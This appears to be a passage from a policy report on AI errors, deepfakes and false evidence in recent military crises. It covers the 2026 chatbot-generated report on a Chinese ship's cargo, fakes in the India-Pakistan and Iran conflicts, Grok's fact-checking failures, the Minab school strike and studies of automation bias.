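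AI would have helped least with the simulated attack of November 1979, especially if the model had been trained on simulated attacks. Lin calls this the "test tape" problem and argues that AI cannot fix it. Checking satellites against radars does not solve it either. RAND points out that this can catch an error in one type of sensor, but not a fault elsewhere in the system or an event that looks genuine on both.

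A warning centre could give its software some of the missing information, such as a record of every test in progress and a direct line to each sensor, but it would still need people who can say they do not trust the result. In 1980 Strategic Air Command could telephone NORAD, whose officers could check the sensors and report that they showed no attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* warns that if an AI system had produced the false picture, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because the officers might not have known how the system had produced it.

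## The chatbot report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, an intelligence analyst circulated an ordinary-looking report through the US military that contained a false, chatbot-generated sentence about a Chinese ship's cargo. In June 1980, a broken chip had put false numbers on American warning screens, but officers who could check the sensors soon dismissed them.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They named none of their sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters involved, did not respond to CNN, and neither is known to have commented since.

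### What CNN reported

The analyst, who worked in US special operations, had intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that this intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific. The analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases. The chatbot concluded that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.

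The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into the report "just before the planned operation" and found that the analyst had made it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

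Second-hand accounts disagree about who found the error. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In CNN's text, that analyst wrote the report and unnamed officials made the discovery, so the newspaper probably misread CNN's account. If the analyst had caught the mistake, the analyst's own checking would arguably have worked, though late. In CNN's version, the analyst never noticed the error, and it came to light only because people about to act on the report looked into it.

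| Question | What CNN's reporting supports |
|---|---|
| Did armed personnel prepare to board? | Yes, according to two sources |
| Were aircraft in the air? | Yes, according to one of those two and another source |
| How long before the boarding did officials stop it? | "Just before", with no figure in hours or minutes |
| Who had approved the boarding? | Not reported |
| What was the ship carrying? | CNN could not find out |
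| Which chatbot was it? | Unknown, and it could have been a commercial or a government system |

CNN had four sources for the plan to intercept the ship, which is fairly good support. But no document has become public, and if all four sources learned of the episode from the same internal account, they amount to one. The Pentagon's silence slightly supports CNN's report, because an invented story would have been easy to deny.

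The missing approval matters for judging how close the boarding came to happening. A senior commander, or even the president, might want to decide personally whether to seize cargo from a Chinese ship. If nobody at that level had yet agreed, at least one more person might have asked questions before anyone boarded. The aircraft may also have been there only to watch the ship.

### How the chatbot could have got the cargo wrong

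Later accounts mostly call the error a hallucination. CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, would fit several different mistakes:

- The chatbot may have invented an item that was not on the manifest. Anyone who compared its answer with the manifest would have noticed.
- It may have taken a harmless item for a dangerous one. Manifests describe goods briefly, and many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. The international customs heading for centrifuges, for example, covers cream separators and clothes dryers. Catching this mistake takes an engineer, as it did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.
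- It may have linked the manifest to an intercepted message about another ship or another shipment. Checking the names and dates in the original message would expose that, though nobody at the NSA made such a check on the afternoon of 4 August 1964.

The wording of the analyst's question would help explain the answer. Asking a model what a cargo is will often produce a different reply from asking whether the cargo could be part of a nuclear programme. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a personal newsletter that quotes CNN at length, states as fact that words such as "Iran", "China" and "nuclear" pushed the model towards the most dramatic story. That is plausible, but nobody has published the question or the reply.

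A public chatbot could not normally search secret intercepts, so the tool was probably one the government runs on a classified network, unless the analyst pasted the intercepts in, which would have been a serious security breach. A government tool would not necessarily be more reliable. A former senior official told CNN, as quoted in the newsletter, that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during the war, but nothing published connects either product with the ship. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that older and cheaper chatbots make things up more often than the newest ones. Because the model is unknown, the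 episode cannot show how often the best systems of 2026 make this kind of mistake.

As in circular reporting, combining the sources may also have made the conclusion look better supported than it was. A reader who learns that a finding drew on both public information and signals intelligence will tend to assume that each pointed to nuclear parts, when possibly neither did. The manifest might have listed machinery, an intercept might have mentioned the ship, and the chatbot might have supplied the connection itself.

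Brittiney V, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes an operation in late 2025 in which American special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean, removed Chinese-made parts that officials believed were going to Iran's missile programme, and let the vessel go. Anyone who remembered that operation had some reason to believe the new report, and the war with Iran made it more believable.

But a plausible claim still needs a reliable source. Suppose a chatbot flags 90% of the cargoes that contain nuclear components and 20% of those that do not, a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If 1 in 100 suspicious cargoes contains such components, a flagged cargo has about a 4% chance of containing them. If wartime intelligence justifies a starting estimate of 1 in 10, the chance is about 33%. Either figure is high enough to justify asking an expert to read the manifest but far too low to justify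 boarding the ship.

### Why the standard format mattered

A chatbot's answer is easy to recognize on a screen, where the question appears above it, and most users know that such programs make mistakes. When the analyst had the answer rewritten as a standard report, the signs that it came from a chatbot disappeared. Officers are used to relying on documents in that format, and Schuler reports that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

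Before language models, a report's format was some evidence of its quality, because writing a proper report took training and several hours of work. Suppose that 95% of sound analyses and 20% of careless ones once reached readers in the correct format. Correct formatting then had a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 in favour of the analysis being sound. If software now formats almost everything correctly, the ratio falls to about 1, and the format is no longer evidence of quality. Readers who have learned over a whole career to trust the format will probably take years to adjust.

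Distance made the problem worse. The Middle East is Central Command's area, but the intelligence came from a Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The people planning the boarding had probably never met the analyst and could not judge the report by who had written it. Most readers of Curveball's reports had been just as far from their source, but the readers of this report also did not know that a chatbot was involved.

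### The checks that failed and the one that worked

The analyst either didn't check the chatbot's answer or checked it and missed the error. Automation bias may explain this, but the analyst may also have lacked the knowledge to test the answer, because it takes a specialist to recognise a centrifuge part from a line on a manifest.

The reporting doesn't show whether anyone else reviewed the analyst's report before it went out. Since 2007 a directive on analytic standards has required US intelligence agencies to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from the analyst's judgement. If the analyst had fully followed those standards, readers would have learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Commands under wartime pressure may well release urgent reports with less review than a finished assessment gets in Washington.

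Commanders then started preparing before anyone had checked the evidence for the conclusion. That was not necessarily wrong, because aircraft can turn back, and a ship that might carry nuclear components could reach port while analysts argue. Preparing and checking at the same time is sensible, provided that someone has to finish the check before the first irreversible step.

Officials finally caught the error by asking where the claim came from. They could reach the analyst and check the manifest, and they had far more time than a missile would have allowed, because a cargo ship travels at perhaps 15 knots and aircraft can follow it for days. They cancelled the operation once they knew the truth, which makes this an unusually clear case of a mistaken trigger.

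It is not clear why they asked. If a rule requires staff to examine the sources before every boarding, the military had a working safeguard that would probably have caught the report on any day. If one officer happened to be curious, the catch was luck and can't be relied on to happen again. The difference matters more because comparable errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources as reported by The Maritime Executive.

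After the strike on an Iranian school, the retired general Jack Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times, in remarks summarised by The Decoder, that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. His remarks apply here too, because a rule that a specialist must check each AI finding will achieve little if the specialists have gone.

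### The push to adopt AI quickly

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, published an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy meant to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Schuler describes plans for AI support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project was to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. The Jerusalem Post quotes a memo that promised to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", including those working with secrets. In his speech announcing the strategy, Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

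The Pentagon also kept its principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and staff to use appropriate judgement. These principles are broad and do not specify what an analyst should check before sending a report. Adoption is also decentralised. Organisations use different tools under different safety procedures, and CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

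A rule issued in October 2024 covered almost exactly this situation. It barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. The rule was in a framework published with National Security Memorandum 25, President Joe Biden's memorandum on the use of AI in national security, which President Donald Trump's administration has since revoked. It is uncertain whether the rule was still in force in spring 2026. Even if it was, a lawyer could argue that a report drawing on a real manifest was not based "solely" on AI.

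A warning label would have addressed the problem at the right point, by alerting readers that the familiar format no longer meant what it used to. But it would not have corrected the report's description of the cargo, and an analyst in a hurry might have left the label off even if the rules required it.

Officials have serious reasons to adopt AI quickly. They argue that the United States might one day fight China, and the side with better AI would find targets and move forces sooner. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe saying that a risk-free approach "doesn't exist". In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". Adversaries have the same tools. Schuler reports that Anthropic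 stopped an Iran-linked user who had Claude help build software for tracking US naval forces from public information.

Six days after CNN's story, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The department's top AI officer was also rejecting calls to slow AI development, describing them as "unilateral disarmament". On a platform of that size, even rare errors happen regularly. If each of 2 million users relied on one factual answer a week, and one answer in 1,000 contained an unnoticed error, the military would be relying on 2,000 wrong answers a week. Most would concern budgets or spare parts and do little harm, but nobody can predict which ones will end up in a report about a Chinese ship.

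The argument for speed is strong for sorting large amounts of material. Overworked people misread the Tonkin intercepts and failed to notice that Iraq's tubes matched its rockets, so refusing to use AI also has risks, and there are no public figures comparing the error rates of analysts with and without it. But one of CNN's sources, as quoted in the newsletter, said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and the argument for speed does little to excuse what happened with the ship. Rereading the manifest would have taken minutes, and the operation had lasted long enough for aircraft to take off.

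### The senators' letter

Within days, three Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They asked for the inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, to investigate with unrestricted access. The senators were Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, who holds the same position on the Armed Services Committee; and Chris Coons, who leads the Democrats on the subcommittee that funds defence.

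The senators wanted the inspectors to examine the aborted boarding and a strike in the Iranian city of Minab. An AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated map data in the Minab strike, although Semafor's sources blame people for it. The senators also asked whether the military had kept other serious failures secret, and wanted more of the eventual findings made public. In their view, the Pentagon's strategy treated governance as an obstacle. They criticised the revocation of Memorandum 25 and accused the Pentagon of harassing an AI company that had resisted the use of its products in fully autonomous attacks.

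They wrote carefully about the ship, referring to "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination". Warner's position gives him access to classified information, but the letter does not confirm CNN's story. They did name Special Operations Command Pacific as the source of the circulated intelligence.

The senators demanded, among other things, that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could meet that standard, just as none could promise reports free of human errors. Requiring stronger checks as the possible consequences grow would be more practical, and the senators partly recognised this by giving special weight to intelligence that might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

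No inspector general is publicly known to have opened an investigation, and neither Hegseth nor Clayton is known to have replied. As members of the minority party, the three could not issue subpoenas on their own. An investigation would be worthwhile even if it only established why officials examined the basis for the report when they did.

### Would a boarding have started a war?

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is right only if the boarding nearly happened and would probably have led to war. There is reasonably good evidence that it nearly happened. Whether it would have led to war depends on how China would have reacted, and past incidents suggest that China would probably have stopped short of force.

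The nearest precedent is from 1993, when the United States accused the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which waited at sea for weeks because ports in the region would not let it dock. The two governments agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present. The inspectors did not find the chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise. China protested angrily but took no military action.

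In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed faulty maps and a wrong address. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts but again did not use force. The seizure of Chinese-made parts in the Indian Ocean in late 2025 did not lead to fighting either, though the newsletter does not say the vessel was Chinese.

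A boarding in 2026 would have been more provocative than the Yinhe inspection, because China had not agreed to it. In peacetime, a warship needs the consent of the country where a ship is registered to board that ship on the high seas, except in a few cases such as piracy. CNN's sources did not say where this ship was registered. The United States was at war with Iran and might have claimed the wartime right to search neutral ships for goods going to an enemy, but China would almost certainly have rejected that claim.

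The search would also have found nothing. American officials would have had to explain that a chatbot had made a mistake, and Beijing might not have believed them. The Chinese government never accepted that the embassy bombing was an accident, and blaming an AI would have sounded like an even weaker excuse.

The Maritime Executive wrote that a boarding would "almost certainly" have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which seems about right. China could have demanded an apology and compensation, cancelled talks, or restricted exports of rare earths, as it did during the trade dispute of 2025. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the state-run Global Times after CNN's story, Feng (2026) quoted Chinese analysts who called for the two countries to work together on AI safety. That reaction was mild, but no boarding had happened,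 and it came months later, four days before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington.

War was possible but unlikely, and the source's phrase overstates the danger. The risk would have risen sharply if a crew member had died or a Chinese warship had been close enough to intervene. China has kept naval escorts in the Gulf of Aden since 2008 and has a base in Djibouti. Its navy is far stronger than in 1993, when it could do little for the Yinhe. After one mistaken boarding, Beijing might well have ordered its warships to accompany merchant ships through the region, and American troops acting on another false report would then have had to board in front of them.

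## Fake and disputed images in the India–Pakistan and Iran conflicts, 2025–2026

Most synthetic media in recent conflicts has circulated publicly on social networks and television, unlike the false sentence about the Chinese ship, which spread through the US military's own reporting system. The largest record of such media comes from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and from Iran's wars with Israel and the United States in 2025 and 2026.

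### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two nuclear-armed countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May.

On 8 May a video appeared in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. It was a fake that required little more than an old recording and a cloned voice. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference he gave on 27 December 2024, where the same journalists sat in the same order and wore the same clothes. In the fake, his lips did not match the words, and a detection program rated the audio 99% AI-generated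 but the images only 3%.

The Indian channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal reported the admission as fact. All four later withdrew or rewrote their reports. In Pakistan, the Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) debunked the video the day it appeared, and Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025) did so in India by the following afternoon.

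But many people who saw the video on X never saw a correction there. X relies on Community Notes, short corrections that users write and the platform displays under a post. The table shows how unevenly these notes appeared. Most of the figures come from *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. The stadium figure comes from Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*.

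| False item on X | Views | Community Note |
|---|---|---|
| AI image of a stadium in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, in ruins | 9.6 million | None |
| Film of a plane crash in Philadelphia, presented as an attack on the port of Karachi | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Pakistani government montage containing video game footage | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| Text post saying the port of Karachi was "in ashes" | 2 million | None |
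| Chaudhry video, most-viewed copy | 824,800 | None |
| AI video of President Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | 793,300 | Within a day |

ISD suggests that the video of Trump was easier to recognise as a fake because he is so well known. If so, fakes are hardest to recognise when they show the regional generals and spokesmen whose words matter most in a local crisis.

Khan and colleagues examined 437 misleading posts on X and found Community Notes on only 73, about one in six. On both sides, old or unrelated footage, such as film of Gaza with a new caption, was more common than anything made with AI.

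Some people spread falsehoods knowingly. One Indian account with more than 460,000 followers told readers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on Karachi's port based on such posts. On 9 May the port's official account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, but the port later blamed the announcement on a hacker.

Politicians also spread misleading material. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared a report of the Karachi attack illustrated with a picture from a 2023 naval exercise. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted a Daily Telegraph front page calling his country's air force "the undisputed king of the skies". The newspaper had not printed any such article, and Geo News judged in *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* that the page was probably AI-generated.

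Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have ordered or changed an attack because of a fake. India's stated reason for fighting was the Pahalgam killings, which were real. Khan and colleagues write that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation", but they do not identify a military decision it affected. The fighting also stopped while many false claims were still uncorrected. The harm to civilians is easier to establish. Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026) describes how the falsehoods added to people's hardship in both countries.

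The content of the fakes may explain part of this. Pakistan's commanders knew without relying on the internet whether their port was burning and how many jets they had lost. Many of the fakes also showed the maker's own side winning. A public that believes it has won may accept a ceasefire more easily, whereas a convincing fake massacre would probably make people less willing to accept one.

### Asking a chatbot whether a video is real

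During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many people on X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the videos they were watching were real. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June. The study used another language model, GPT-4.1, to identify nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with checking claims and exposing misinformation.

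The most detailed test examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which had over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times. In 31% of its replies before a Community Note appeared, Grok accepted that the video showed damage in Tel Aviv. In another 3%, it accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. It sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

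That error rate makes a "yes" from Grok weak evidence. Suppose it had recognised every genuine video as genuine. Its likelihood ratio for this kind of fake would still have been only

$$\frac{1.00}{0.31} \approx 3.2$$

A user who thought the video had an even chance of being real should have raised that estimate to about 76% after one "yes" from Grok, or less if Grok also rejected some genuine videos. This calculation is based on one video, so it cannot be applied to Grok's work in general. DFRLab also looked at more than 170 Grok replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, and Grok consistently replied that it could not verify the claim.

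Once the Community Note was up, Grok cited it 67 times to reject the airport video, though it still sometimes called the footage real. Much of the improvement therefore came from checking that people had already done. Accurate news reports, however, could mislead Grok. When asked about another AI video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it cited CNN and CBS reports of real Iranian strikes and concluded that the video was real too. Those reports were good evidence that an attack had happened but did not show that the video was genuine.

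Grok made similar mistakes the following year, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Persian-language fact-checking group Factnameh, describes how users passed off real footage of an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza as an Iranian attack on Israel. Grok said the footage was recent and from Tehran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) also found accurate replies that cited professional fact-checkers, but it studied replies that mentioned Factnameh, which are more likely than most to be right. Neither report gives an overall error rate for 2026.

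X pays some users according to the views and shares they attract. Critics quoted in RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* say this encourages false war footage.

### Fake satellite pictures

In 2022, commercial satellite pictures let outsiders confirm that Russian troops were massing around Ukraine. Forgers exploited people's trust in such pictures during the 2026 Iran conflict. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a fake "before" and "after" comparison of an American radar in Qatar that Iran had supposedly destroyed. The post had more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026).

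The "before" picture was a real Google Earth image from February 2025, but it showed an American naval base in Bahrain. Someone had used AI to add the damage in the "after" picture. The cars were in the same positions in both pictures, although they were supposedly taken a year apart. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found Google's invisible AI watermark in the "after" picture.

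However, genuine satellite pictures showed that Iran had damaged the Bahrain base, including a white dome visible in the fake Tehran Times picture. Missiles had reportedly hit the American air base in Qatar as well. Someone who learned only that the Tehran Times picture was fake might have concluded that neither base had been hit.

One account on X impersonated MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company, using its name and logo to post a fake image of a burning Qatari refinery. The smoke plumes in the image were nearly identical. Meanwhile, many commercial satellite companies had restricted their sharpest images to prevent their use in targeting, which left outside investigators with fewer genuine images to work with.

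Genuine images remain the best way to disprove a false one. After a militant attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, images circulated showing the civilian terminal on fire. Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* describes how pictures from the satellite company Vantor helped prove them false. A government with its own satellites can make the same comparison privately, but one that has to buy images may find that companies have stopped selling them.

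### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children. Other counts differ somewhat, but all the main ones exceed 100 children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran.

By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike. The New York Times first reported the finding, and the Washington Post confirmed it through its own sources in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States had still not accepted responsibility five months after the strike, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

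The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel military. According to Just Security, satellite pictures show that by 2016 it was separate from the base and had a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) reports the Times's finding that Central Command officers used this outdated information to draw up the coordinates.

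There had been chances to correct the error. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and recorded them in a note that others missed. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

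Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside the Maven targeting system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) argues that the strike showed Maven moving faster than people could validate its targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report, but its headline is much stronger than the investigators' finding.

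These accounts can mostly be reconciled. The wrong label was years old and could have caused a disaster without AI, just as faulty maps led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999. AI probably contributed by speeding up the campaign so much that nobody rechecked the building, even though its playgrounds were visible in satellite images. But the reported alerts suggest that software flagged the problem and people chose not to stop.

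The full investigation might show how much each cause contributed. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers were withholding a nearly finished report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

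### The liar's dividend

When the families buried their children, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but investigators verified that it was real (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). The Iranian embassy in Austria then posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack and linked it to the school. PolitiFact reports that this picture was AI-generated, and posting it made doubts like those about the graves more reasonable.

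The children had died, but anyone who wanted to deny the strike could now cite the backpack image as a proven fake and ask whether the graves were fake too. Every exposed forgery adds to the liar's dividend in this way, because a guilty party only has to show that real evidence could be fake.

Iran's government had helped create the problem. Alimardani and Rigot note that it had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. In June 2025, some Iranians assumed the government was inventing the civilian death toll until they saw for themselves what the strikes had done. They also distrusted Israeli warnings to leave areas that Israel was about to bomb, which could be fatal. AI-generated emergency alerts circulated among the genuine ones.

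Amateur detection can make matters worse by discrediting real images. Garbled coordinates helped expose a fake satellite picture of an Iranian airfield in 2026. But when Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza, posted online to raise money for food, people saw the garbled English on his real blanket and wrongly took it as proof that he was AI-generated.

The liar's dividend at Minab seems to have been small where it mattered most, in the Pentagon's investigation. The investigators had American strike records and satellite pictures, and they reached a preliminary conclusion within two weeks despite the accusation about the graves. Outsiders without such records were easier to confuse. In a crisis, they may include allies deciding whom to support or a rival government deciding whether an apology is sincere.

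### Has a fake ever caused an attack?

The best-known earlier cases involved much cruder fakes than today's. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The man it named had left that job months before. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry answered publicly that the threat was fictitious. Neither country is known to have moved its forces.

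On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a deepfake of Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it he told his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not match the body well, and the voice was too deep. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video denying it. No unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake.

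In March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, and Islamic State claimed responsibility. The Russian channel NTV then broadcast a video in which Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, seemed to gloat over the attack and hint at Ukrainian involvement. Forgers had combined footage from real Ukrainian interviews with a fabricated voice. Russian leaders blamed Ukraine, but they had reasons to do so without the video, and Russia had already been at war with Ukraine for two years. Like the separatists' Donbas videos of 2022, the fake supported an accusation that suited the Russian government.

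No synthetic image, video, recording or text is publicly known to have caused a state to use force. The closest case is that of the Chinese ship in 2026, in which AI-written text prompted a military operation that officials stopped before anyone boarded.

That record is reassuring only up to a point. Governments seldom publish what persuaded them, and it took 41 years for NSA's history of the Tonkin intercepts to come out. Good video generators are also new. If there have been ten serious crises since they appeared, a number chosen only for illustration, then a clean record would still be compatible with a risk of about one in four per crisis, at 95% confidence:

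$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

### Lin's three scenarios

Herbert Lin, who proposed the checklist for uses of AI in nuclear forces, is more worried about how AI affects the information around those forces. In his Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026), Lin points out that language models let many more people produce convincing falsehoods in bulk. He also presents three hypothetical scenarios of nuclear escalation. Drollette writes in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (2026) that these scenarios show how AI could shape perceptions, contaminate intelligence and destabilise the signals nuclear powers use to communicate their intentions to each other.

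All three dangers concern what leaders believe, so they do not depend on a machine controlling any weapons. In Lin's account, people would still start the nuclear war, so the AI Frontiers argument that people, not AI, would start one does not rebut him.

Of the dangers posed by false evidence, its effect on public perceptions has the most examples. Indian viewers heard on national television that their army had taken Islamabad, and ministers on both sides repeated fabricated claims. These examples don't show a misled public making a government feel compelled to attack. In May 2025, both governments accepted a ceasefire despite the false reports their publics had been watching. A fake showing hundreds of dead civilians, released before either side had agreed to stop fighting, would put more pressure on them to attack than anything that circulated that month.

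No public evidence from these conflicts supports Lin's claim, in an extract printed in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". The United States could check whether its radar was intact by calling the base. India and Pakistan had radars, intercepts and reports from their own units. A forger would have to deceive several of these sources at once, or choose a subject that none of them covered.

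Some claims are hard to check. A government cannot call an enemy's missile base to verify a report, and it may have no other evidence to compare with a recording of a foreign general. Lin also argues that large numbers of fakes give analysts "plausible but false leads" that they have to take seriously. If a team can properly check 20 items a day and forgers supply 200, at least 180 will go unchecked, and a genuine warning may be among them. Analysts can immediately dismiss fake footage of damage to their own bases, but not a false report that the other side is moving warheads.

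Secret intelligence also offers less protection against errors that arise inside the system. The chatbot in the ship case got the cargo wrong even though it had access to signals intelligence. At Minab, the false information was an old entry in an official database. Shanahan warns that AI throughout the nuclear command system could give leaders "false confidence" in the information they receive. Judging by this evidence, errors in a government's own tools and files are a more immediate danger than foreign forgeries.

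The 2016 tweet comes closest to showing the danger of false signals, because a minister of a nuclear power responded to a threat that nobody had made. But Pakistan and Israel were not fighting at the time, and Israel had time to deny the threat. Forgers now have better tools for imitating officials. In 2025 someone used a cloned voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to seek information from his counterparts, as Muhammad Ali Baig describes for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

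Governments judge a nuclear threat by military activity as well as words. A real threat would normally come with movements of aircraft, submarines or mobile launchers, some of which satellites and intercepts might detect. If nothing has moved, a recorded threat is weak evidence. In a serious crisis, though, forces on both sides will already be moving for defensive reasons, and a forged order could seem to explain those movements. The accused leader might then record a denial, and the other side would have to decide whether that was also fake.

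## Experiments on trust in AI advice and on escalation

Unlike real cases, experiments can show how often officials would act on a false report from an AI, because researchers can give many people the same problem and change one thing at a time. Researchers have often tested trust in machine advice this way and have run many war games with language models, but they have hardly ever given players false evidence and let them choose a response.

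### Do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

The largest study of military AI advice, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a simple aircraft identification task. Respondents saw a picture of a plane and had seven or ten seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been tested extensively, others that testing was still under way.

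When people received AI advice, those least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 29% among people with more familiarity, then fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, since people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it.

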